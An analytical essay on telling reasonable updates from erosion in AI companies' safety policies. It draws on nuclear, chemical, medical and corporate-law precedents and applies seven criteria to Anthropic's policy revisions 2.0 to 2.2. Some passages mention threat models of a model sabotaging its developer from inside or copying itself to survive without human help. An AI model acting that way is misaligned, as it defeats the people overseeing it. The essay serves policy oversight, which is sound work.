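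The last criterion prevents operators from making a riskier design look safe by choosing a more favourable calculation. An operator may adjust its method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, but may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved it for the intended use. This rule would also work well for AI policies. OpenAI changed its method of evaluation in April 2025 when it stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned models. Under a similar rule, it would have had to justify that change separately, even if every threshold had stayed the same.

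The "minimal increase" tests are harder to borrow. They entered the rule in a 1999 revision that gave operators more freedom. The NRC's staff proposed treating an increase in an accident's consequences as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the plant's calculated value and the regulatory limit. A separate guideline value for each type of accident would also apply. The staff and the industry agreed on the 10% figure, but in a letter that year, an advisory committee told the NRC that the figure lacked sufficient justification and asked for a fuller discussion of incremental changes.

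Small changes can add up because the rule compares each change with the safety report as updated by earlier changes. Suppose a plant's calculated radiation dose after an accident is 5 units and the limit is 25. The first change could add 2 units, which is 10% of the gap of 20, and the second could add 1.8, which is 10% of the remaining 18. After five such changes the dose would be 13.2 units, more than two and a half times the original, though no single increase was more than minimal. Only the separate guideline value would stop further changes from moving the dose closer to the limit. A reviewer of AI policies who borrowed the test for single changes would also need a fixed ceiling.

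Even experts have trouble applying the word "minimal". The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) reports complaints from NRC staff that the official guidance left it unclear how much the likelihood of an accident or malfunction could rise before the increase was more than minimal. One inspector with over ten years' experience had gone back to the original rulemaking documents to find out what the word meant. The office responsible for the process, however, thought the guidance was the best in existence.

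Reviewers of AI policies often have no agreed baseline for risk. For example, there is no accepted figure for how often a given model would help someone build a weapon, so a reviewer cannot say whether a new clause raises that rate by 1% or 50%. The criteria on new kinds of accident are easier to adapt, because a reviewer can ask whether a revision could cause harm in a way the company has never analysed.

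The nuclear rule also applies to far more changes than a review of AI safety policies would. According to the same audit, operators screened about 475 proposed changes per reactor each year, and only about five needed a full evaluation. Each site applied for about one amendment a decade based on the eight criteria alone. AI companies revise their policies a few times a year at most, so a reviewer can examine every loosened clause.

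### The San Onofre steam generators

The best-known dispute over the rule concerns the San Onofre plant in southern California. Between 2009 and 2011, its owner, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators in two reactors, which are heat exchangers with thousands of thin tubes that carry hot water from the reactor. Edison concluded that it needed amendments for some related technical specifications but not for the new generators themselves. This was normal practice. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) found that since 1989, 53 plants had replaced their steam generators under the rule and six had done so after an amendment.

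On 31 January 2012, a tube in Unit 3 leaked after about 11 months of operation. The radiation dose to the public was tiny, but inspectors found that tubes had been rubbing against one another, and eight tubes later failed pressure tests. Edison closed both reactors permanently in June 2013.

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which made the generators, traced the worst wear to a kind of vibration that nobody had seen before in nuclear steam generators of this type. According to its *Root Cause Analysis Report for tube wear*, a Japanese engineering guideline said that designers did not need to consider this vibration if they had controlled a related one in another direction. More precise manufacturing made the problem worse. Workers had made the gaps around Unit 3's tubes smaller and more uniform than those in Unit 2. This was meant as an improvement, but it roughly halved the force holding the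 tubes in place. About 160 tubes in each of Unit 3's generators then wore against their neighbours, compared with two tubes in the whole of Unit 2. This is a reason for reviewers of AI policies not to assume that a clause coded *tighter* makes anyone safer.

The NRC's staff concluded that the rule was still adequate, even for large and complex replacements. Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, explained that the rule is meant for deciding which changes need the regulator's approval. Operators are supposed to verify the design first, under separate quality rules. Edison's evaluation could not account for the design error because nobody had recognised it. The NRC did find that Edison had broken the quality rules by failing to verify the design.

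The environmental group Friends of the Earth argued that Edison had needed an amendment for the replacement. In October 2015, the NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* rejected this argument, finding Edison's conclusion consistent with the rule. It acknowledged one minor violation, because Edison had switched software for a stress calculation without showing in its evaluation that the NRC had approved the new method for that use. Edison later showed that the NRC had approved it. The Inspector General was less satisfied with this explanation, because inspectors had relied on approvals for "similar" uses at other plants, while the rule's word is "intended".

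The Inspector General also examined the NRC's own 2009 review of the evaluation for Unit 2, which inspectors had checked as one of 35 items in a routine sample and found no problems with. Experts who reexamined the evaluation after the shutdown found poorly supported conclusions and at least 14 changed methods that Edison's screening had not mentioned. The Inspector General concluded that there was "no assurance" that the inspectors had been right to agree that no amendment was necessary.

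A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office went further, telling the Inspector General that, in hindsight, Edison should have requested an amendment and that the NRC would not have approved the design. The second claim is doubtful, because NRC reviewers might have relied on the same industry knowledge that had misled the designers. The missing methods are much stronger evidence against the evaluation, because an inspector in 2009 could have noticed the omission without knowing that a tube would leak.

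Mitsubishi's report has the opposite weakness. It opens by stating that the investigators used hindsight and did not judge whether anyone's decisions had been reasonable at the time. That distinction is useful, but it is also convenient for a manufacturer facing blame. Mitsubishi does admit that it underestimated the speed of the flow around the tubes because it used the wrong measure of the gaps between them. A careful check during design could have caught this error, though Mitsubishi says correcting it would not have revealed the unfamiliar vibration.

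The rule may also have influenced the design. Edison told Mitsubishi from the start that it intended to use 10 CFR 50.59. The design team considered ways to reduce the proportion of steam around the tubes, which contributed to the vibration, but rejected them partly because they might have made the replacement harder to justify under the rule. Similarly, because California's law requires AI companies to justify only a "material modification" of their safety frameworks, a company might split a large revision into small ones or choose a weaker improvement that looks less like a change.

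Even a licensed baseline can become outdated. Regional NRC staff noticed that many changes made to San Onofre's steam generators over 25 years had never been added to the plant's safety report. The NRC's instructions gave project managers 90 days to review each update to such a report, but they met that deadline for only five of 21 sampled updates from various plants. A frontier safety policy will also be a poor baseline if the company's safeguards no longer match it and nobody has recorded the differences.

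The nuclear rule may soon become looser. In July 2026, the NRC proposed letting operators use probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate the chances of different accidents, to show that an increase is minimal. Some changes of method would no longer need approval if the operator used an NRC-approved process for checking its models. The NRC aimed to have a final rule ready for the commissioners' review around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC argues that better models can currently trigger an amendment just because they differ from the old ones. AI companies make a similar argument when they replace old tests, but under the proposal the NRC would at least have approved the process for checking new models.

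### Chemical plants and the Flixborough pipe

In US chemical plants, the company usually approves its own changes. A 1992 workplace safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), covers processes that use highly hazardous chemicals. Before changing the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must address the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any changes to operating procedures, how long the change will last, and who must authorise it. The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before restarting the process. Replacements that meet the original design specification, called "replacements in kind", are exempt.

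An accident in England 18 years earlier shows why each of these questions matters. In March 1974, staff at the Nypro chemical works near Flixborough found a crack in one of its six reactors, which stood in a row and held hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, under pressure. The company removed the reactor and joined the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe. Their openings were at different heights, so the pipe had to bend, and flexible bellows connected it to the reactor at each end. On 1 June the plant exploded, killing 28 people.

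The Court of Inquiry, which reported in 1975, blamed the temporary pipe. The company's staff had checked that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe would withstand the pressure, but they had not calculated the forces on a bent pipe between bellows. Their only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The post of works engineer was vacant, and nobody on site had the mechanical engineering qualifications to see the problem.

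Some engineers later argued that another failure came first and broke the pipe, so the explosion is weak evidence about the pipe itself. Even if they were right, the missing calculation is good evidence that the company made a bad decision, because it had made a dangerous change without adequate checks and someone could have pointed this out before the restart.

The chemical rule is closer to AI companies' situation than the nuclear one is, because inspectors can examine the records later but don't normally approve each change. An AI company could answer most of the five questions about a policy revision without estimating catastrophic risk. Asking how long a change will last would be particularly useful for temporary exceptions, such as relaxing a safeguard to get through a busy release. If the exception had a stated end date, the company would have to either restore the safeguard or justify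 the exception again.

The exemption for replacements in kind transfers less well to AI safety policies. Engineers can check whether a valve meets its specification, but a company can describe new wording as a clarification even when it gives the company more discretion. The technical checks also differ. Nypro could have calculated the forces on its pipe with the engineering knowledge of 1974, but an AI company has no comparable way to calculate whether its misuse filters will still work against next year's attackers.

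### Medical software with its changes approved in advance

Makers of medical AI often want to retrain their software after it goes on sale. If every significant update needed a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), some improvements would reach patients slowly. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

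The FDA's guidance, finalised for AI software in December 2024, recommends that a maker's plan for changing its software have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each new version, including the results a version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. A maker that departs from the plan will generally need to submit a new application.

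A hypothetical company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan lets it retrain the software on images from new scanner models if each new version finds at least 95% of strokes in a separate set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than the current version. A version that finds 94% fails, even if the company has already promised it to hospitals. The company can't lower the threshold to 93% after seeing the result and still rely on the plan.

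An AI company could do something similar by publishing a threshold together with the evidence that would lead the company to raise or lower it. Anthropic, for example, could have listed in its first policy the findings that would justify testing less often than every three months. OpenAI's conditions for adjusting its safeguards after a rival's release partly do this, since they limit its choices in advance, but they don't include a test with a definite pass mark.

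The FDA can refuse a maker's plan for future changes. Stroke software also does one job, so its maker can compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses. Frontier models have many uses, and the abilities that matter most for safety are hard to test safely. A company writing its first threshold for a new danger may also not be able to predict why it will later change that threshold. A plan would work best for parts of a policy that the company already understands, such as how often to test. Reviewers would still have to judge unexpected revisions without a plan.

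### Clinical trials before and after the data

Researchers running a clinical trial write a protocol that states whom they will enrol, what treatment they will give and which result will decide whether the treatment works. For US trials of new drugs, the company or researcher responsible must generally submit an amendment to the FDA and get an ethics board's approval before changing the protocol in a way that significantly affects participants' safety or the trial's scientific quality. They can make a change first and report it afterwards if it removes an immediate danger to participants.

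This exception would suit AI policies. A company that discovers a serious weakness in its safeguards should be able to add protection the same day, without waiting for a review. Loosening a policy to save money or speed up a release is rarely so urgent.

Statisticians also distinguish between decisions made before and after researchers have seen the results. ICH E9, an international guideline from 1998, says that researchers should settle the analysis plan before they learn which participants received which treatment, and should record both dates. Otherwise they could try several analyses and keep the one that makes the treatment look best. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of appearing to show a benefit. A researcher who picks the main outcome after seeing the results has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of being able to report a success.

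Rules alone have not stopped researchers from changing a clinical trial's main outcomes after writing the protocol. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan et al., 2004) compared the protocols of 102 Danish trials with the published articles. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or left out at least one main outcome. The comparison was possible because an ethics committee had kept the original protocols.

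For a policy revision, the corresponding dates are when someone first proposed the new threshold and when the company first saw test results near the old one. If the proposal came first, the results can't have prompted it. Otherwise, the revision deserves more suspicion, though it could still be reasonable, because testing a real model may be how the company discovered that it had defined the threshold badly.

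Trial researchers can often hide who is in each treatment group until the analysis plan is final. An analysis they devise after seeing the data can suggest a question for another trial, but it doesn't count as confirmation. AI developers can't hide results from themselves in this way, because they have to watch a model's abilities while they train it. If they change a safety threshold, they could still keep some of the benefit by applying the old one to the model they have already tested and the new one only to later models.

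### Directors and the business judgment rule

Company law has a way of judging decisions without relying on their outcomes. Under the *business judgment rule*, courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless someone rebuts this presumption, judges will not replace the board's decision with their own, even if the decision lost a lot of money.

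The directors of Trans Union lost this protection in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). They had approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without reading the agreement. The price was well above the market value of the shares, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent because they had not properly informed themselves. In a 2009 case about Citigroup, by contrast, a Delaware court dismissed claims that the directors should have foreseen the bank's losses on risky mortgages. The court said the public warning signs cited by the shareholders did not show that the board had acted in bad faith, and it warned against judging business risks in hindsight.

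The evidence is mixed on whether judges can set aside a known outcome. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) described a case to 167 federal magistrate judges and told them how an appeal had ended. When the judges then said which result had been most likely, the result they had heard strongly influenced their answers. In later experiments, the same researchers found that judges who knew a search had found something and judges who did not know made similar rulings on whether police had good grounds for it. Detailed legal rules on searches may have helped, since the judges could compare the facts with established categories instead of estimating a probability.

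None of these experiments tested the business judgment rule. Rachlinski has argued that courts use rules like it partly because they cannot judge such decisions fairly in hindsight. If so, the rule limits the harm from hindsight bias by keeping judges from ruling on whether a decision was wise. It doesn't make them better at judging that, and it lets some careless decisions go unpunished.

Like the court, reviewers of AI policies can ask what the directors read before approving a revision, how long they discussed it, whether they heard from people who disagreed, and who stood to gain. But a sound process would not show that the revision was reasonable, because a well-informed, honest board can still approve a revision that the evidence doesn't support.

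The presumption in the directors' favour is also poorly suited to judging changes to safety policies. Courts defer to boards partly because shareholders chose to invest, can spread their money across many companies, and profit when a risk pays off. People who might die in an attack that a model made possible have made no such choice. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. But Delaware law gives those decisions similar protection, so a revision could be legally safe for the directors even if it eroded the policy.

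## Criteria for telling a reasonable update from erosion

After comparing the texts and reconstructing the decision, a reviewer may have dozens of facts that support different conclusions. The seven criteria proposed here help the reviewer reach a verdict. Some adapt rules from other industries, such as the nuclear rule that requires operators to justify a new evaluation method separately. Nobody has tested the seven together, and both companies and critics could abuse any of them, so the table includes the most likely abuses.

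The reviewer applies the criteria to one clause at a time, and only to clauses coded *looser* or *unclear*. One revision can contain both a reasonable update and an erosion, so a single verdict on the whole document would mislead.

| Criterion | Question | Evidence | How a company could pass falsely | How a critic could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information | What has the company learned since it adopted the old clause, and did it already know the reason then? | Dated test results, incident records and research; the reasons it gave for the old clause | Present an old argument as a recent lesson | Demand proof that only a disaster could supply |
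| Timing | How close was a model to triggering the clause? | Test results and launch dates from the surrounding weeks | Change the clause early, once internal forecasts show trouble coming | Suspect every revision near a launch, although companies launch models all the time |
| Symmetry | Would the opposite evidence have led the company to tighten the clause? | Published conditions for moving either way; what the company did after bad results | Tighten something cheap in the same revision | Treat every loosening as bias and every tightening as publicity |
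| Replacement | Is the offsetting measure in force now, and does it address the same risk? | The measure's start date and test results | Cite a plan, or a measure that already existed | Reject any substitute that differs from the old rule |
| Distance | How far has the clause moved from the fixed baseline? | The first version of the clause and every later one | Justify only the latest step | Assume that the first version was right |
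| Openness | Did the company list the change, explain it and follow its own procedure? | Changelog, redline, announcements, board minutes | List the change where few people will look | Call a change secret because the company did not advertise it |
| Checkability | Can outsiders still tell whether the company complies? | Numbers, dates and defined terms in the clause | Replace a number with longer wording that sounds more rigorous | Prefer a rule that is easy to check to one that works better |

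New information and replacement matter most, because either can make it reasonable to loosen a policy. A director who can read the test results may need only these two criteria. Outsiders usually can't read them, so they also need timing, symmetry and openness to decide how far to trust the company's account. Distance affects how much the company has to justify. Checkability matters in its own right, because people lose something when they can no longer tell whether a company complies, even if it does.

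A common weak reason for changing a rule is a drawback the company already knew about when it adopted the rule. Suppose a company introduces monthly security drills, notes that each will take two days of staff time, and drops them a year later because each takes two days of staff time. It has learned nothing about safety and has only become less willing to spend the time. But critics can take this objection too far, because a company may know that a rule will be burdensome without knowing how burdensome.

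### Reversing the change and reversing the evidence

The symmetry criterion is related to the *reversal test*, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 to detect status quo bias, an unjustified preference for the way things already are. Their main example was enhancing human intelligence. Someone who thinks that making people cleverer would have bad consequences should consider whether making them less clever would have good ones. If both changes seem bad, that person must think that people's present level of intelligence is about as good as any other could be, and should explain why. If they don't, Bostrom and Ord think there is reason to suspect bias.

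They allowed that the status quo may sometimes be best. Switching can take time, money and effort, and a change may carry risks that nobody understands yet. People may also have relied on a promise in a safety policy, which is a reason to keep it even if another rule would have been better from the start.

A critic who opposes lengthening a testing interval from three months to six should therefore consider shortening it to six weeks. If that also seems wrong, the critic needs a reason to think that three months, a figure the company chose with little experience, was about right. For example, six weeks may be too short to test properly, while a model could improve a great deal in six months. Likewise, a company that wants six months should be able to explain why it doesn't want nine.

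To apply the symmetry criterion, the reviewer imagines the opposite evidence rather than the opposite change. If a company decides to test less often because a year of tests found nothing alarming, the reviewer asks whether alarming results would have led it to test more often. If the company loosens a rule after good results but doesn't tighten it after bad ones, the rule can only get looser.

Nobody can observe what a company would have done under different circumstances, so the best evidence is a set of conditions, published in advance, for tightening or loosening its policy. If no such conditions exist, a reviewer can look at how the company responded to unwelcome results in the past.

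### Version 2.0: six months instead of three

When Anthropic replaced its original policy in October 2024, it also reviewed its first year under that policy. It said in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it had fallen short of the requirements in a few cases, and that all of them posed minimal risk. Anthropic described four shortfalls on its policy page.

| Shortfall | Anthropic's response |
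|---|---|
| One round of tests finished three days late | A six-month interval |
| New tests of autonomy took the place of the policy's placeholder tasks, arguably without a required policy update | Clearer wording |
| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability | Systematic tracking of such gaps |
| Tests in one area did not set out to establish the policy's safety margin | No fixed margin |

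In two of the four cases, Anthropic missed a requirement and then relaxed it. This can be reasonable, since a rule that a well-meaning team can't follow may be a bad rule. But a reviewer should ask whether hiring more testers would have solved the problem just as well.

The reason for the longer interval, that frequent deadlines had crowded out thorough testing, was only partly new. Anthropic had already written in the first version that "serious, meaningful evaluations may be very time consuming". The following year added real but modest information about how this worked out in practice. Anthropic also reported that its teams had used the three days past the deadline to improve the tests. That is a good argument for allowing some slack around the deadline, but it hardly shows that the interval had to double.

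No new measure covered the longer gap. The trigger based on a fourfold increase in effective compute limited the harm, but it dated from 2023, so it was not added to make up for the change. The same revision also weakened this trigger by removing the safety margin.

Under the first version, Anthropic aimed to design tests that would flag a model while its effective compute was still one sixth of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided being flagged could be scaled up fourfold before its next test, which would bring it to at most two thirds of that level. This calculation is possible only if the size of the margin is known. Anthropic said the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise figure. That is probably true, but it also means the original assurance was weaker than it looked.

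The timing gives little reason for suspicion. Anthropic said its models were still well short of the thresholds, and it did not activate the stricter safeguards for another seven months. It was also open about the change, because it listed the longer interval, gave a reason and voluntarily disclosed its own shortfalls.

The new interval is much harder for an outsider to check than "every 3 months", which could be checked against a calendar. Under version 2.1, which kept the new interval, a full assessment becomes due once six months' worth of improvements have accumulated, and Anthropic should "ideally" finish it within about a month. One reader of the forum post *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that Anthropic now promised to test "routinely" and should have committed to a full assessment at least every six months.

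On symmetry, a commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, another forum copy of the announcement, reasonably asked why Anthropic needed more flexibility rather than less after a year in which it had presumably learned more about the risks. The commenter also asked what would ever cause the company to make clear commitments. Anthropic's changelog contains no answer, although the same revision tightened the policy in some ways, for example by adding a threshold for automated AI research and a process for internal criticism of its assessments.

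The same critic had to withdraw part of the complaint. The comment originally said that Anthropic had abandoned tests defined in advance and let its chief executive decide whether a model was dangerous. Another reader pointed out that the old policy hadn't fully specified its tests either, and that the chief executive could only approve or reject a case that staff had made. The critic apologised for reading too quickly but maintained that the old triggers had been more objective. That seems right for at least one trigger. Under the first version of the policy, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it passed half of a listed set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

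Version 2.0 turned that trigger into a "checkpoint", which led to more testing and faster preparation but not automatically to stricter safeguards. This change may have mattered more than the one to the testing interval. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It said it no longer thought these abilities required ASL-3, but it published no evidence for that view.

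Based on the public record, lengthening the interval by some amount looks like a reasonable update, but it is impossible to tell whether six months was the right length.

### Version 2.1: a promise to stay one level ahead

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. It couldn't write sensible rules for abilities that no model had yet, so it would write them one level at a time and always have rules ready for its next model. The promise also committed Anthropic to choosing its tests before it saw the results, much as researchers do in a clinical trial.

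Version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, dropped the promise. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explained that keeping it would "add unnecessary complexity" because dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

The explanation justifies organising the promise differently, but not dropping it. A model might become dangerous in biology long before it could automate AI research, so "an ASL-4 model" does not refer to one kind of model. But Anthropic could have promised to define the tests for the higher weapons threshold before training a model that crossed the lower one. The difficulty of writing the tests was not new information either, since Anthropic had warned in 2023 that accurate tests for ASL-4 might be hard to develop.

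The replacement addresses a different risk. Reconsidering the thresholds at each upgrade helps keep them up to date, but by then the company already has the more capable model and may know how it performs. Two other rules partly served the same purpose as the old promise. Whenever Anthropic upgraded a model's safeguards, it had to confirm through a further assessment that the model didn't need even stronger ones. It also had to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

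Anthropic also fulfilled part of the promise on the same day it dropped it. Version 2.1 added a higher weapons threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. The new threshold defined a dangerous ability for the next level, but Anthropic did not define the tests that would give warning of it and postponed the details of the matching safeguards to a later update.

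The timing looks worse than for version 2.0, because Anthropic dropped a duty that was about to fall due. It activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 less than eight weeks after the change. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company had acknowledged, when it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that future models might need these safeguards.

When Claude Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released an ASL-3 model without publicly defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, although the changelog dates the decision to drop the promised definition to version 2.1. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its policy at any time, citing the procedure involving the board and the Trust. That procedure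 makes a careless change less likely, but outsiders can't see what the board discussed.

Obsolete then had to amend its article after Anthropic pointed out that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete added this correction and a narrower, more accurate complaint that the promised warning tests were missing. It also clarified that a redline on Anthropic's website mentioned the change.

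The word "quietly" is therefore only partly fair. Anyone who read to the end of the policy would have found the decision and the reason for it. But most readers would have seen only the summary on Anthropic's policy page, where the company called the revision "minor updates" and listed the new promise without mentioning the one it replaced.

This clause seems more like erosion than a reasonable update, though the erosion is probably small. That verdict would be unfair if Anthropic wrote its tests for the higher thresholds before it saw how Claude Opus 4 performed, and dated drafts could show whether it did.

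### Version 2.2: which insiders count

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, widened the exemption in the ASL-3 security standard from "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state to all sophisticated insiders. In the footnote that makes this change, Anthropic defines insiders as sophisticated if they have access to "systems that process model weights", or can request it for a limited time, regardless of their skill. An ordinary engineer with the right permissions is therefore a "sophisticated insider", and the standard no longer requires Anthropic to be able to stop that engineer from stealing a model.

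Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that the standard covers. With weapons, it feared that many people would use a model without its filters. That would be more likely to result from a jailbreak that worked on every request than from theft, and only a few employees could steal a model. With automated AI research, the main danger was that a model would sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

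These are arguments rather than findings, and Anthropic mentioned no test, incident or study from the 44 days since version 2.1, which had kept the old wording. The argument about weapons also has a gap, because a thief could publish the model's weights, giving large numbers of people access to the model without filters.

Nine days after the change took effect, the safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) criticised it in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*. He pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees could get this kind of access, and suspected it might be a large share of the technical staff. The standard was still supposed to stop organised criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. It also had to last until a model reached the next threshold, by which time a stolen copy could be worth far more.

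Greenblatt's most serious charge was that Anthropic had weakened its security standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. Writing on 23 May, he said Anthropic had announced the ASL-3 safeguards the day before, which was eight days after the change. He worried that the company's security had fallen short of the old standard when it found that it needed ASL-3. But he also suggested innocent explanations, such as Anthropic having met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. He did not think temporarily weaker security for this particular model was a big deal in itself.

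A reviewer on 14 May would not have known that the announcement was coming, although Anthropic's warning about future models was already public. It is still fair to count the announcement against the company, because it is evidence of what Anthropic's leaders already knew on 14 May. The company could hardly have prepared a launch like this in eight days.

The new definition depends on access records, so an auditor could apply it more easily than the old phrase "highly sophisticated", but the change also makes compliance harder for employees to check. Greenblatt noted that security-conscious employees can judge their company's defences by thinking about how easily they could steal the weights themselves. If the standard doesn't cover these employees, they can no longer use that test to tell whether the company complies.

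Anthropic was fairly open about the change. It published a redline and a changelog entry with its reasons. Greenblatt used the word "quietly", but he also said he appreciated the page where Anthropic tracks such changes. Calling the revision "minor" was less helpful, because nobody outside the company could judge whether it was.

The timing of the change in version 2.2 and the lack of new evidence point towards erosion. But if only a dozen people had the relevant access, and Anthropic watched them closely, the change may have made little difference. Outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether it was a reasonable update or erosion.

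### Version 2.2 against version 1.0

Comparing version 2.2 with the original policy, as the distance criterion requires, gives the following picture of the clauses that may have become looser.

| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular testing | Every three months | After six months of accumulated improvements |
| Safety margin | A factor of six in effective compute, as an aim | Informal forecasts |
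| Early signs that a model could copy itself and survive alone | ASL-3 safeguards | More tests and preparation |
| Tests for the next level | Ready before training a model at the current level | No promise |
| Theft by states under ASL-3 | Not possible "without significant expense" | Out of scope if a state specifically targets Anthropic |

Anthropic made at least the first three changes in version 2.0, so most of this distance came from one openly announced rewrite rather than many small steps. The last row is the hardest to code because a targeted attack is expensive anyway, so the two versions may differ little in practice. Anthropic said in its 2.0 changelog that it had "clarified" which attackers the standard covered, and a reviewer who sees that word should check the old text.

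In these changelogs, Anthropic gave a separate reason for each change. Under the distance criterion, it also has to justify the changes taken together, for example by explaining whether less frequent testing is still safe without a fixed margin. A critic also has to consider all the changes, including the new thresholds for weapons and AI research added in the same period, which are not in the table because they tightened the policy.

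### Combining the signs

When the decisive evidence is missing, a reviewer has to weigh signs that point in different directions. One way is to start with the odds that a change is erosion and multiply them by a *likelihood ratio* for each sign. This ratio is the chance of seeing the sign if the change is erosion, divided by the chance of seeing it if the change is a reasonable update.

Nobody has collected enough revisions with known answers to measure these ratios, so all the numbers here are invented. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds and finds three signs:

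- The change came shortly before a model would have triggered the clause. The reviewer thinks this happens with 60% of erosions and 20% of reasonable updates, so the ratio is 3.
- The company's public summary left the change out. The reviewer considers this twice as likely with erosion, so the ratio is 2.
- A new safeguard against a closely related risk is already running. The reviewer considers this half as likely with erosion, so the ratio is 1/2.

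The odds of erosion become 1 × 3 × 2 × 1/2 = 3, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

This calculation is right only if the signs are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't change how informative the others are. The first two may not be, because a rushed launch could explain both the timing of the change to the clause and the careless summary. If the second sign adds nothing once the reviewer knows the first, the two together multiply the odds by 3 instead of 6. The odds are then 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, or 3 to 2, and the probability falls to 60%.

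The reviewer's starting odds matter just as much. If a reviewer thinks that only one loosening in five is erosion, those odds are 1 to 4.

| | Starting from even odds | Starting from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All three signs independent | 75% | 43% |
| First two signs share a cause | 60% | 27% |

People who know the same facts could therefore reasonably end up anywhere between 27% and 75%. They can use the calculation to find out why they disagree, though not to settle the disagreement. If two reviewers differ only because one thinks the summary was careless and the other thinks it was deliberate, they know which question to ask the company.

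The method also makes it harder to count only the signs that suit one side. If 60% of erosions and 20% of reasonable updates come shortly before a trigger, then 40% of erosions and 80% of reasonable updates do not. A critic who multiplies the odds of erosion by 3 when a change comes shortly before a trigger must therefore multiply them by 1/2 when it does not. Similarly, a company's defenders who treat a replacement as evidence of a reasonable update must treat the absence of one as evidence of erosion.

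A reviewer does not need the calculation if they can read the test results and the results clearly support the change. The change is then a reasonable update, however bad the timing looked.

### Three possible verdicts

The reviewer can give each clause one of three verdicts: *reasonable update*, *erosion*, or *cannot be told from the public record*. It makes sense to set the boundaries between them before calculating. A reviewer might call a change erosion if the probability of erosion is above 80%, reasonable if it is below 20%, and undecided otherwise. With those boundaries, all four results in the table above are undecided, so the verdict would be the same whether or not the first two signs shared a cause.

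An undecided verdict should come with a list of what would settle it. For Anthropic's three revisions, the list might look like this.

| Revision | What outsiders don't know | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, testing interval | Whether the three-month schedule made the tests worse, and whether a smaller change would have fixed that | Comparisons of rushed and unrushed tests; any proposals for four months or for short tests in between |
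| 2.1, tests for the next level | Whether Anthropic wrote the tests before it knew how the new model performed | Dated drafts of the tests, and the date of the model's first results |
| 2.2, insiders | How many people the exemption covers, and whether Anthropic met the old standard | The approximate share of staff with access; the last security assessment before 14 May; the dates when someone first proposed the change and when Anthropic decided that it needed ASL-3 |

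Anthropic could publish most of this without revealing trade secrets. Publishing the security assessment might help a thief, but an outside reviewer could read it in confidence and report only whether the company had met the old standard.

A company could take advantage of the undecided verdict, since the less it publishes, the harder it is for anyone to call a change erosion. A reviewer can counter this by treating a refusal to answer as evidence. A company with a good answer would usually give it if doing so were easy and safe, so silence on such a question should make the reviewer think erosion is more likely. Silence means very little when the answer would expose a security weakness, because even a company with nothing to hide would refuse. Critics can also abuse the process by asking for another document each time they receive one. This is harder if the reviewer publishes the whole list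 of questions with the verdict and says in advance which answers would count in the company's favour.

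## The removal of Anthropic's pause commitment, judged as of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is harder to judge than the three revisions before it. The main obstacle to judging those was missing evidence. Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length, but people who had read the whole explanation still disagreed, partly because they had different views of what happens when one AI company pauses and the others continue.

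A reviewer on 24 February could read the new policy, Anthropic's announcement and a long post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. Much of the criticism appeared over the next five weeks, but a reviewer can still use the parts that rely on facts people could have known that day.

### The old commitment and its exception

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements for them. "Scaling" meant making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms, so the commitment covered training as well as release. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

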